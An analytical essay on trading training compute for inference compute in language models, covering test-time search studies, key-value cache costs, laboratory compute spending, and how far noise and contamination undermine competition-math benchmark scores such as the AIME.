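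Pass@k is a more serious limitation, because it counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right. If all the LAMBADA passages were equally hard, the small model's 49.9% would mean about a 2.5% chance of success per attempt, compared with about 14% for the larger model, which scored 27.3%. These figures are rough because the passages vary in difficulty, but a user with no way to recognize the right answer among 27 would probably still prefer the larger model.

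The law gives little support to the idea that large training runs are becoming optional. Both models in the table used the same training compute, and the small one was trained on more text. Extra attempts reduce only the last term of the formula, so the losses due to limited parameters and training text remain.

It even implies that extra attempts help a better-trained model more. Because L is a logarithm, lowering it by a fixed amount multiplies the success rate by a roughly fixed factor. If extra attempts double the rate, a model at 10% gains 10 percentage points and a model at 30% gains 30.

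### Why GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, seemed to show that a leading laboratory could do without a larger training run. Each earlier whole-numbered version of GPT had used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ operations of pretraining to continue the trend. Instead, it probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year.

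Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the reduction to the reasoning methods that appeared around September 2024. Until then, laboratories typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. The new methods made post-training so effective that a model could reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could match an earlier one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training.

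OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 and would probably have got a better model, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time. Reinforcement learning on a larger model takes more compute for every attempt and every experiment, and it needs good training problems, which take time to write. Competitors were putting pressure on OpenAI, and Anthropic's models had been consistently better at programming. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, though Epoch AI is unsure how much that mattered, since OpenAI could have distilled a larger model into a smaller one.

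On this account, the saving in training compute was temporary. Expanding post-training initially added little to the total because it started from about 1% of it. By one estimate, post-training compute is growing tenfold every four months, and at that rate it would equal pretraining after eight months. From then on, tripling it would at least double total training compute. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It warned that shortages of text or of good problems for reinforcement learning could prevent this, and that "training compute" becomes hard to define when a larger model writes a smaller one's data.

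OpenAI has since released GPT-6, but there seems to be no public figure for its training compute, so the prediction remains open. Josh You (2026), in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that OpenAI's compute spending is growing threefold a year. That growth makes a larger training run affordable, but it doesn't show that OpenAI carried one out.

### How laboratories divide their spending

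Company accounts give a rough test of the equal-spending argument. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training and $1.8 billion on inference, a split of 74% to 26%. These figures come from September 2024 investor documents, which included projections for the last quarter, and they probably leave out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products. For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI estimates $4.1 billion for research and training and $2.7 billion for inference, a split of 60% to 40%.

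Newer figures from Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing show that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026 (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Most of it went to research and development, and less than a third went to serving customers.

These splits favor research and training, but by much less than a factor of ten, so they are consistent with the argument's weaker claim that neither side should dominate. Part of the imbalance may be due to timing, because Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and much of its research is for models that customers will use later. The gap is smaller if its $4.1 billion for research and training in 2025 is compared with its bill for serving customers in the first half of 2026 alone, which could have been nearly $3 billion.

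The comparison also depends on what counts as training. For GPT-4.5's final training run, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the lowest values gives $130 million, and multiplying the highest gives $1.2 billion. Even the higher figure is less than a quarter of OpenAI's $5 billion, and much of the rest must have gone to experiments and to models OpenAI did not release. If only final runs counted as training, OpenAI probably spent more on inference than on training in 2024. Counting experiments seems fairer, because laboratories use them to learn how to train better models, but the equal-spending argument doesn't explicitly account for them.

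Since then, Anthropic's compute has become both more plentiful and more expensive. You puts its bill for compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $10 billion, more than for the whole first half of the year. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17 billion in the third, while an operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million. Anthropic mainly blamed compute bought on short-term contracts, which costs much more than compute under its multi-year deals.

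A laboratory in that position has a strong reason to make its models cheaper to run, and overtraining is one way to do it. Epoch AI expects a compute shortage to push everyday users toward smaller, cheaper models and to push companies to serve models more efficiently. Small models could then become more common even as the largest training runs keep growing.

The accounts can't show how much compute goes to inference in the technical sense, because research budgets also include a lot of inference, such as generating solutions for reinforcement learning and distillation. Researchers also use models to do their own work. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, was recently doubling about once a month. A company that moved money from pretraining to any of these uses would run models much more, but its accounts could show the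 same split between research and serving.

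## How much inference compute it takes to match a larger model

Several groups have measured how much inference compute a smaller model needs to match a larger one, but most underestimated it because of how they counted it.

### A first measurement on a board game

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, made the first clean measurement of the trade-off between training compute and inference compute. Jones used Hex, a board game won by the first player to connect their two sides of the board. He trained about 200 networks of different sizes by self-play, on boards of up to 9 × 9 cells, and then varied how many positions they could search before each move. On the largest board, a network trained with ten times as much compute needed only about one-fifteenth as much search to play equally well, down to the minimum of a single position.

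Jones had assumed that compute at play time was worth much less than training compute, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. The likely reason is that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in every possible position. The exchange rate alone isn't enough to decide how to divide compute between the two, because the best split also depends on how many games the network will play. A network that will play a billion games should be trained more and rely less on search than one that will play a single game, because the search has to be run again at every move.

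### A fourteenfold larger model

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) worked out the same trade-off for language models. It compared Google's PaLM 2-S* with a model that had about 14 times as many parameters on 500 problems from MATH. The larger model gave one answer per problem.

The small model could use its extra compute to write up to 256 solutions, with a process reward model choosing among them or discarding weak ones step by step. It could also revise its own work, after fine-tuning on sequences of wrong answers that ended in a right one. Revision turned about 38% of the model's correct answers back into wrong ones, so a vote or a verifier had to choose among the versions.

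The best method depended on the problem's difficulty. Snell and colleagues had the small model attempt every problem 2,048 times and sorted the problems into five equal groups by its success rate. On easy problems, a chain of revisions worked best, since the first answer was usually close. On harder ones, the model did better with a mix of revisions and fresh starts. Step-by-step search helped on moderately hard problems, but on easy ones it got worse with more compute because it found wrong solutions that the reward model scored highly. With the best method for each group, the small model needed as little as a quarter of the compute that ordinary sampling required (16 solutions instead of 64, for example).

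To compare this with the larger model, they held total compute constant, including pretraining. Making a model M times larger, with the same training text, multiplies both its training compute and its inference compute by M. A developer who keeps the small model can spend the difference on inference, which then grows by a factor of

$$M+3\,\frac{D_{\text{pretrain}}}{D_{\text{inference}}}\,(M-1)$$

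Here D_pretrain is the number of pretraining tokens, and D_inference is the number of tokens that the larger model would generate over its lifetime. The first M is the compute the larger model would have used to answer. The rest is the saved training compute, and the 3 comes from using 6N operations per training token but only 2N per generated token. Snell and colleagues call the ratio of inference tokens to pretraining tokens R. With M = 14, their three test cases work out as follows:

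| R | Use of the model | Inference compute the small model can use, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | Light | 258 |
| 0.79 | Nearly as many tokens as in pretraining | 63 |
| 22 | Heavy | 16 |

For a heavily used model, the saved training compute leaves little extra compute for each answer. With OpenAI's 36 trillion generated tokens a year and roughly 10 trillion training tokens, R would be 3.6 after one year and the multiple would be 25.

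Generating training data is at the other extreme. If rStar2-Agent's 8.4 million training solutions were as long as its AIME solutions, they total about 78 billion tokens. Alibaba had pretrained the base model on 36 trillion tokens, so R is about 0.002 and the multiple is about 18,000. Along with the answer key, this helps explain why small models have gained more from self-generated data than from search at answer time.

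In the experiment, the small model with extra compute generally did better on easy and medium problems, and did so more often when R was low. The larger model did better on the hard problems and, when R was 22, on some of the others. On the hardest group of problems, no method made much progress with any amount of search.

A problem's difficulty matters so much because search can only select a correct answer if the model sometimes produces one. If the small model solves a problem in 0.1% of attempts, 258 attempts have only a 23% chance of including a correct answer, and the verifier still has to identify it. A larger model can solve the problem in a higher percentage of attempts.

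Several choices in the study favored the small model. Snell and colleagues sorted the problems by difficulty using the answer key and 2,048 attempts per problem, eight times their largest search budget, but didn't count the compute for those attempts. They measured search by the number of solutions written and left out the compute for scoring them. The larger model didn't use voting or a verifier and wasn't trained to revise its answers. It was also trained on no more text than the small one, although the Chinchilla scaling law generally favors spending part of a larger training budget on more text. Search lost on the hard problems despite these advantages, so that part of the result is the most convincing.

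### One billion parameters against 405 billion

Six months later, a much bolder comparison drew wide attention. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, gave small models a process reward model and the best of three search methods, and compared them with large models that answered once. These are some of their scores:

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters, one attempt | 71.4% | 23.3% |
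| Llama 3.2, 1 billion, with search | 66.2% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion, search budget of 512 | 72.2% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion, with search | 75.6% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, one attempt | 97.3% | 79.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with search | 95.2% | 83.3% |

The 1-billion-parameter model beat the large one on MATH-500 by four problems out of 500. On the AIME it solved three problems and the large model solved seven, and the bigger search budget lowered the small model's score. The result for the 3-billion-parameter model is stronger because it beat the large model on both tests, though by only two problems on the AIME. The distilled 7-billion-parameter model beat R1 by about one problem on the AIME but lost to it on MATH-500.

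Liu and colleagues also report that the small models reduced total compute by a factor of 100 to 1,000, but their totals give a factor of 225 for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 79 for the distilled model. These totals are almost entirely pretraining, because the only inference they include is from the tests. The Llama model was pretrained on 9 trillion tokens and generated about 51 million in the comparison, so R is about 0.000006. These totals would be right only for a developer who trained a model and used it only for the benchmark.

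The factor of 79 has two further problems. First, Liu and colleagues counted all 671 billion of R1's parameters, but R1 uses only 37 billion of them on each token. Based on those 37 billion alone, R1's pretraining took 4.4 times as much compute as the small model's. Second, the small model learned from R1's solutions, so it could not have existed without R1's training run.

Inference compute alone is the better comparison. Liu and colleagues put it at 3.07 × 10¹⁷ operations for the 3-billion-parameter Llama and 4.25 × 10¹⁷ for the 405-billion-parameter one, a saving of 28%. By the 2N formula, the first figure corresponds to about 100 times as many tokens as the second. It seems to cover only the model that wrote the solutions, and not the reward model that read them. The reward models in the study had between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters, so I recalculated the total for three sizes, assuming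 that the reward model reads each token once:

| Reward model | Small model's inference compute (405-billion-parameter model = 1) |
|---|---|
| Not counted | 0.7 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 1.1 |
| 7 billion | 2.4 |
| 72 billion | 18 |

So the small model probably used more compute per problem than the large one. Even without a reward model, the distilled model used about four times as much inference compute as R1, which has 37 billion active parameters.

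rStar-Math is another example of expensive search. For its best AIME score of 53.3%, it generated about a million tokens per problem. That takes 1.4 × 10¹⁶ operations for the 7-billion-parameter solver, and the preference model about doubles it. DeepSeek-R1, released in the same month, scored 79.8% in a single attempt, and a solution of 10,000 tokens takes it 7.4 × 10¹⁴ operations. rStar-Math therefore used nearly 40 times as much compute per problem for a much lower score. R1's training took more compute, by roughly 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations if the 7-billion-parameter base model saw 18 trillion tokens. The saving on each answer would cover that after about 100 million problems.

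Liu and colleagues found that search with a good reward model made a tenfold difference in model size almost irrelevant on MATH-500. Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters scored between 76.8% and 83.8% without search, and between 90.6% and 91.8% with it. On the harder AIME problems, better training helped more than search. Search raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score only from 13.3% to 36.7%, while a model of the same size distilled from R1 scored 63.3% in one attempt.

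### Rates among released models

Snell et al. and Liu et al. mostly used models that wrote short solutions, combined with search. Reasoning models instead use inference compute to write one long answer. Fernando Ruiloba Portilla's analysis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gives a rate for reasoning models by plotting published benchmark scores against tokens used.

To score 70% on GPQA-Diamond, the best models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 14 times as many tokens as the best trained with 10²⁵, close to Jones's factor of 15.

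The agreement is partly a coincidence, because Jones measured search in compute and Ruiloba Portilla measured it in tokens. A model with a tenth of the training compute is usually smaller, so each of its tokens takes less compute. If both groups of models followed the Chinchilla proportions, the smaller ones would have about a third of the parameters, and generating 14 times as many tokens would take only about 4.5 times the compute. Many recent models don't follow those proportions, so the true factor could be higher or lower.

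In every half-year of releases that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores eventually stopped rising as models used more tokens. Newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens, and on the AIME the number of tokens at which scores peaked rose with each half-year. Even so, models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget.

These data are observational. Each point on the curves averages the top five or ten scores in a range, so different points can represent different companies, training methods and release dates. A company that can afford ten times the training compute probably also has better data. Part of the apparent effect of compute may therefore come from who trained the model and when.

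gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released on the same day, allow a cleaner comparison. The first has 117 billion parameters, 5.1 billion of them active, and the second has 21 billion, 3.6 billion active. The larger model took nine times as much training compute and scored higher at every token budget, though by the 2N formula it uses only 1.4 times as much compute per token. How much the smaller model could catch up by using more tokens depended on the benchmark. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model improved five times as much per extra token as the smaller one, while on tau2-bench, a test of AI agents, the smaller model gained more per token.

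Even this pair differs in the amount of training data as well as size. If the larger model has 1.4 times the active parameters and nine times the training compute, the 6ND formula implies it trained on about six times as many tokens.

In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) had one large teacher model answer the same prompts twice, once with its reasoning mode on and once with it off, to isolate the effect of longer reasoning. They then trained pairs of equal-sized student models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, one on the long answers and one on the short ones. The reasoning students usually did better. On mathematics problems without multiple-choice options, a 3-billion-parameter student that reasoned averaged 55.4%, slightly more than a 14-billion-parameter student that answered directly.

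The reasoning students wrote 7 to 15 times as many tokens as the students that answered directly. If a 3-billion-parameter reasoning student wrote seven times as many tokens as a 14-billion-parameter direct student, it used 1.5 times as much compute. When Boizard and colleagues compared students at equal inference compute, a larger model that answered directly usually did as well as a smaller reasoning model or better. But on open-ended questions, which include competition problems, reasoning models did better from 7 billion parameters upward. On open-ended mathematics, the 7-billion-parameter reasoning student scored 66.3% and the 14-billion-parameter direct student 53.6%. When the students trained only on mathematics, the scores were 73.6% and 66.3%.

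Small reasoning models also used much of their compute on wrong answers, which were up to twice as long as their right ones. Stopping long answers early didn't help, because accuracy fell along with the compute. *Rethinking Model Efficiency* (2026) describes a more extreme case with questions about images, in which a 4-billion-parameter model that wrote about six tokens beat a 2-billion-parameter model that wrote about 500.

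### The memory that long answers need

All these comparisons count tokens or arithmetic operations. A chip also spends time fetching numbers from memory, and for long answers this can take longer than the arithmetic.

As a language model writes, it stores some numbers for every token in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. To write the next token, the chip normally reads the entire cache. Writing the 10,000th token requires reading the entries for the 9,999 before it, so the total amount of reading grows with the square of the answer's length.

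Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, built this into a cost formula. For a model with N parameters that writes L tokens after a short prompt, the cost is about

$$C\approx 2NL+rDL^2+IDL^2$$

D measures how much cache each token adds, and r accounts for cache entries that the model uses in several calculations at once. I is the number of operations the chip can carry out in the time it takes to fetch one number from memory. The first term is the 2N operations per token. The second is the arithmetic for attention over the earlier text, and the third is the time spent reading the cache, converted into operations. On modern chips, I is so large that the third term is usually the largest. Sadhukhan and colleagues estimate that beyond about 4,000 tokens, attention takes 10 to 1,000 times as much compute, by this measure, as the arithmetic with the parameters.

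The chip also has to fetch the parameters from memory, but the formula leaves this out. A busy server reads the parameters once for all the users it is answering at the same time, while each user's answer has its own cache.

This is bad for small models because their caches are not much smaller than those of large ones. Qwen3-0.6B takes up 1.2 GB, but its cache for 32,000 tokens takes up 3.5 GB. Qwen3-32B has 53 times as many parameters, but its cache for the same text takes up 8 GB, only 2.3 times as much. Across the Qwen3 family, doubling the parameters increases the cache by 18%.

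If we count only parameters, a 14-billion-parameter model uses as much compute to generate 8,000 tokens as a 4-billion-parameter model uses to generate 28,000 (Sadhukhan and colleagues say 24,000). If we also count the cache, the smaller model can generate only about 9,000 tokens with the same compute.

Sadhukhan and colleagues then tested Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on the 2024 AIME, with different limits on answer length. Below about 14 billion parameters, switching to a larger model improved accuracy more than using the same amount of compute for longer answers. The 14-billion-parameter model beat the 4- and 8-billion-parameter ones at equal compute even where accuracy was under 40%, and only the two largest models benefited much from using more than 10,000 tokens. The threshold was the same for repeated sampling. Choosing models by the new formula reduced the compute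 needed to reach a given accuracy by up to a factor of three.

The threshold differs between sets of models, and was 7 billion parameters rather than 14 billion for those that DeepSeek distilled from R1. It also comes from comparing models in one family with similar training, and VibeThinker-3B has since shown that better training can make up for a smaller size. The size of the cache depends on the model's design. According to Alibaba's published configuration, VibeThinker-3B's base model stores about 37 kilobytes per token, a third as much as Qwen3-0.6B, so a solution of 64,000 tokens needs about 2.4 GB of cache. That is less than half of what the parameters take up at 16 bits each.

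Kim, Ewer and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Bits Are Equal*, studied how best to use a fixed amount of memory when a model serves one user. They tested over 1,700 combinations of Qwen3 model size, numerical precision, answer length and number of attempts on the 2025 AIME and GPQA-Diamond. The best use of memory changed at about 4.2 GB, the size of a 4-billion-parameter model stored at 8 bits per parameter. Below that size, using memory for a larger or more precise model improved accuracy more than using it for longer answers. For example, a 1.7-billion-parameter model with 6,000 tokens beat a 0.6-billion-parameter model with 18,000, though both needed about 2.6 GB. Above that size, longer answers were the better use of memory until accuracy stopped rising.

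Majority voting was also worthwhile only for models at or above the threshold. When a model writes 16 answers at once, each answer needs its own cache. For Qwen3-4B, the caches for 16 answers of 30,000 tokens take up 66 GB, about 16 times as much as the model does at 8 bits.

The Train-to-Test law of Roberts and colleagues leaves out this overhead. That probably made little difference on their tasks, which had short answers, but for long mathematical solutions the best model is likely to be larger than the law predicts.

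### Ways to reduce the cost of the cache

Sadhukhan and colleagues also proposed sparse attention as a remedy. Most of the earlier text hardly matters for the next token, so the model can read only a fixed number, B, of the most relevant cache entries. The total amount read then grows with L × B instead of L², which makes small models competitive again over a much wider range of compute budgets.

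Finding the most relevant entries exactly would require reading the whole cache, so the practical version divides the cache into blocks, keeps an average for each, and reads only the blocks whose averages best match the current token. On the 2024 AIME, it reached the same accuracy as ordinary attention with 8.6 times fewer resources. The smallest model benefited most and could generate about 26 times as many tokens per second. The speed estimates come from measurements of single layers rather than a complete serving system, so real gains may be smaller.

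Sparse attention reduces how much of the key-value (KV) cache a model reads more than how much it stores, because a token skipped now may matter later. *HiSparse* (2026) describes a system that stores the full cache outside GPU memory and keeps only recently used entries in GPU memory. Such a system has to predict accurately which entries to keep there. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) calculates that the usual connection to outside memory is 125 times slower than the memory of Nvidia's B200 chip. In its main example, the cache for a text of 128,000 tokens is 41.9 GB.

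Newer models increasingly avoid building such a large cache. According to *MemOnce* (2026), Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3 use ordinary attention, which still requires a cache, in only some of their layers. The other layers compress the earlier text into a summary of fixed size. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) compares 15 designs and finds that a million tokens need between 1.9 and 305 GiB of cache, with a small model, Jet-Nemotron-2B, needing the least. The threshold of 14 billion parameters therefore describes the Qwen3 models of 2025 and may be much lower, or absent, for models with these newer designs.

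Training a model to write shorter answers also saves inference compute, since the total reading of the cache grows with the square of the answer's length. Qwen3-4B writes about 22,300 tokens per problem on the 2025 AIME and scores 68.3%. In *Thinking-Free Policy Initialization Makes Distilled Reasoning Models More Effective and Efficient Reasoners* (2025), further training brought a shorter mode of the same model to 66.9% with 12,700 tokens, which reduces cache reading to roughly a third. When the original model was instead cut off at 16,000 tokens without such training, it scored only 42.6%, because more than half of its answers were incomplete. Raising the limit from 64,000 to 90,000 tokens did not improve the score.

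### When waiting time matters most

For a single user, many parallel attempts can be faster than one long one, because the chip spends most of its time fetching the parameters and can use them for several answers at once with almost no delay. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured this with a 32-billion-parameter model on MATH-500. A majority vote among parallel answers used about nine times as many tokens as one long answer of equal accuracy, but finished 1.6 times sooner. Going from one answer to 16 raised accuracy by nearly ten points with hardly any extra delay. With 64 answers, the caches began to slow the chip down and accuracy improved little.

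Small models speed up less than larger ones when run on additional chips. Zhao, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?*, ran reasoning models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on one to four chips. Four chips made the 14-billion-parameter model only 1.7 times faster, and the 1.5-billion-parameter models ran slower on several chips than on one. The study is small, preliminary and limited to one benchmark, but it suggests that a developer can't always get a small model's long answers sooner by buying more hardware.

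### What VibeThinker-3B costs to run

VibeThinker-3B, which ties with DeepSeek V3.2 on AIME, needs about a twelfth of the arithmetic per token if DeepSeek V3.2 uses 37 billion parameters per token, as DeepSeek-V3-Base does. Both scores come from single attempts, so if the two models' solutions are equally long, VibeThinker-3B matches DeepSeek V3.2 with about a twelfth of the compute. The saving is smaller if VibeThinker-3B's solutions are longer, and the cache could reduce it further.

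VibeThinker-3B loses its compute advantage over DeepSeek V3.2 when it generates many solutions to each problem. CLR, which checks the claims in 32 solutions, raises VibeThinker-3B's score from 94.3% to 97.1%. If each solution is the same length, writing those 32 takes 2.6 times as much compute as writing one with DeepSeek V3.2, even before any claims are checked. VibeThinker-3B needs little inference compute when its training lets it solve a problem in one attempt, as it does for most AIME problems.

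## Whether the competition scores can be trusted

VibeThinker-3B's compute savings over DeepSeek V3.2 matter only if the two models are about equally good at competition mathematics. The evidence that they are comes from short exams that were public months before VibeThinker-3B came out. Different groups tested the rival models. The best models now miss so few AIME problems that the exam hardly distinguishes between them.

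### Thirty problems are a small sample

Suppose a model can solve a fraction p of all the problems that the MAA might set. If it attempts n of them once each, its score has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A score of 94% on 30 problems has a standard error of 4.3 percentage points, so a model that scores 94% one year could easily score 90% or 98% the next. If two such models made unrelated errors, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of 6.1 points. The actual standard error is smaller because strong models tend to miss the same hard problems. Even so, the 0.1-point gap between VibeThinker-3B and DeepSeek V3.2 is too small to indicate which is better.

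Xu and colleagues averaged 64 runs, but this removes only part of the error. If the model solves problem i with probability pᵢ, and K is the number of runs, the squared standard error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\operatorname{Var}(p_i)+\frac{\operatorname{mean}\big(p_i(1-p_i)\big)}{K}\right)$$

More runs shrink the second term, which comes from chance variation between attempts at the same problem, but not the first, which depends on which problems happened to be on the exam. Suppose VibeThinker-3B always solves 27 of the 30 problems and solves each of the other three in 43% of attempts. The standard error is then 4.2 points with one run and 3.1 with either 64 runs or a million.

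Noise can't explain the main result, though. On AIME 2026, VibeThinker-3B scored 53 points higher than SmolLM3, which is the same size, and that gap is more than five standard errors. IMO-AnswerBench allows more precise comparisons because it has 400 problems. VibeThinker-3B's score on it has a standard error of about 2 points. It trails DeepSeek V3.2 by 1.9 points, which could be chance, and Gemini 3 Pro by 6.7 points, which probably isn't.

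DeepSeek V3.2 also leads VibeThinker-3B by 93.1% to 91.4% on AIME 2025 and by 96.7% to 93.8% on BruMO 2025, a student contest at Brown University. Of the five mathematics tests that Xu and colleagues report, VibeThinker-3B leads only on AIME 2026. No single gap is convincing, but together they suggest DeepSeek V3.2 is slightly better.

### How much the settings matter

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters 20 times each, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. On the shortest tests, the scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. They recommend averaging at least ten runs on a test as short as the AIME.

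In their results, the 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. By the first formula above, a single run at that level has a total standard error of 8.3 points. Variation between runs therefore accounts for only about a third of the variance. More runs can reduce that part, but not the other two thirds, which come from the choice of problems.

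Changing the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, moved scores by up to 15 points. Changing top-p, a setting that excludes the least likely tokens, moved them by up to 8. Scores for the same model with the same settings also differed by up to 8 points between computer clusters. Switching the testing software usually changed scores by only one or two points, but one model scored 22.2% with one program and 17.7% with another.

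Many published improvements disappeared when the models were retested under a shared set-up. The OpenRS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points from reinforcement learning on the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model. In the retest, their three versions scored between 28.9% and 31.3% on AIME 2024, not significantly better than the original model's 28.7%. DeepScaleR, trained from the same model, still showed an improvement, scoring 37.0%.

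This problem affects VibeThinker-3B's score less because the score is an average of 64 runs, and because chance variation between runs matters less at 94% than at 30%. But a score that is stable over 64 runs can still depend on the temperature, the answer limit and the hardware.

The retest casts more doubt on rStar-Math, which reported that self-training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from zero to eight AIME 2024 problems solved without search. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the same base model at 20.7%, or about six problems. Much of the apparent gain may therefore have come from prompting the base model in a format that didn't suit it.

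### Problems the model has seen before

Language models learn from huge collections of web pages, some of which contain test problems with their solutions. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested for this by giving models only the beginning of each problem. In one example, a Qwen2.5 model received "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It completed the question, which is about when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, word for word and correctly answered 7.

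These are the shares of problems whose remaining 40% the models reproduced exactly after reading the first 60%:

| Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the right answer to 53.6% of MATH-500 problems when part of each question was missing. It could hardly have worked those answers out from the text it was given. On incomplete problems from LiveMathBench, which came out after the model, it got only 2.0% right.

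Wu and colleagues then tested whether memorized answers could be mistaken for learning. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards, and its MATH-500 score still rose noticeably. The same training didn't help Llama. Their explanation is that Qwen only had to learn how to format its answers before it could give the ones it had memorized.

One experiment tested reinforcement learning on problems that no model could have seen, using a program that generates arithmetic expressions with 1 to 20 steps. Most of the answers are long decimals, so near misses earned partial credit. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily on problems of 5 and 10 steps, and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the same model before this training. Random rewards brought no reliable gain, and inverted rewards quickly ruined its performance. So reinforcement learning can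 teach a model something on unseen problems, at least in arithmetic, but a gain on MATH-500 is poor evidence that the model has learned anything.

A similar pattern appears between exam years. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that LIMR, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained by reinforcement learning, scored 30.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 20.7% for the base model. On AIME 2025, LIMR scored 7.8% and the base model 8.7%. Balunovic and colleagues also found strong signs of contamination in AIME 2024. The rStar-Math results on AIME 2024 and MATH deserve particular caution, because rStar-Math's solver started from the same model that Wu and colleagues tested for memorization.

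### An exam between pretraining and post-training

VibeThinker-3B's base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, came out in November 2024, so it can't have memorized the 2026 AIME, which took place in February 2026. This rules out the kind of contamination that Wu and colleagues found. However, Xu and colleagues published VibeThinker-3B in June 2026, so the problems could still have entered its post-training data.

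VibeThinker-3B's developers say they removed training samples that shared n-grams (runs of consecutive words) with the test sets. Such a filter catches copied problems but can miss reworded or translated ones. This is a particular concern here because their method rewrites existing problems into new ones. The exam could also have been in the training data of a teacher model trained after February, though that would help VibeThinker-3B only if similar problems came up in its own training data.

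One rough check is to compare scores on the 2025 and 2026 exams. Three of the small models that Xu and colleagues list have release dates in their names, and all three came out before the 2026 exam:

| Model | Release | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B-RL-0530 | May 2025 | 70.2% | 76.0% | +5.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | July 2025 | 81.3% | 79.0% | −2.3 |
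| Ministral-3-Reasoning-2512 | December 2025 | 82.9% | 85.0% | +2.1 |
| VibeThinker-3B | June 2026 | 91.4% | 94.3% | +2.9 |

VibeThinker-3B's improvement is within the range of improvements by models that can't have seen the 2026 problems. This is mildly reassuring, but a model that had seen both exams might improve by the same amount, and a score of 91.4% leaves little room for a suspiciously large increase.

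Anyone can download VibeThinker-3B, so a researcher could give it the first 60% of each AIME 2026 problem and see whether it reproduces the rest. If it couldn't, direct copying would be unlikely, though the model could still have learned from reworded versions of the problems.

### Scores from different testers

In September 2025, *K2-Think* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues) presented a reasoning system with 32 billion parameters from MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, and reported that it matched or surpassed much larger models, including GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek V3.1. The ETH Zurich group behind MathArena published a rebuttal the same month.

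The group found that about half the problems in Omni-MATH-Hard, one of the mathematics benchmarks in the comparison, also appeared in K2-Think's training data. K2-Think had chosen the best of three answers with help from another model, while its rivals answered once. GPT-OSS had also run at medium reasoning effort instead of high. In the group's own tests, K2-Think was competent but did not match GPT-OSS 120B or DeepSeek V3.1. MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* reports that the developers removed overlaps with key benchmarks from the training data for the next version.

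The comparison for VibeThinker-3B is fairer in two of these respects. The model's 94.3% score comes from single attempts, with the CLR results listed separately, and the table uses GPT-OSS's high-effort scores. Contamination is harder to judge than it was for K2-Think, whose public training data the ETH group could search. Xu and colleagues describe their filter but don't report how much it removed.

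The rivals' published scores can also change considerably in another set-up. Vals AI's *AIME* gives results from a company that tested many models in the same way, with eight runs on each of the 2024 and 2025 exams. Its averages for the two years appear here beside the AIME 2025 scores from Xu and colleagues:

| Model | Xu and colleagues, 2025 exam | Vals AI, 2024 and 2025 exams |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 93.1% | 84.6% |
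| GLM-5 | 96.7% | 91.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 91.7% | 86.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.5% | 92.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 96.1% | 95.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92.8% | 95.4% |

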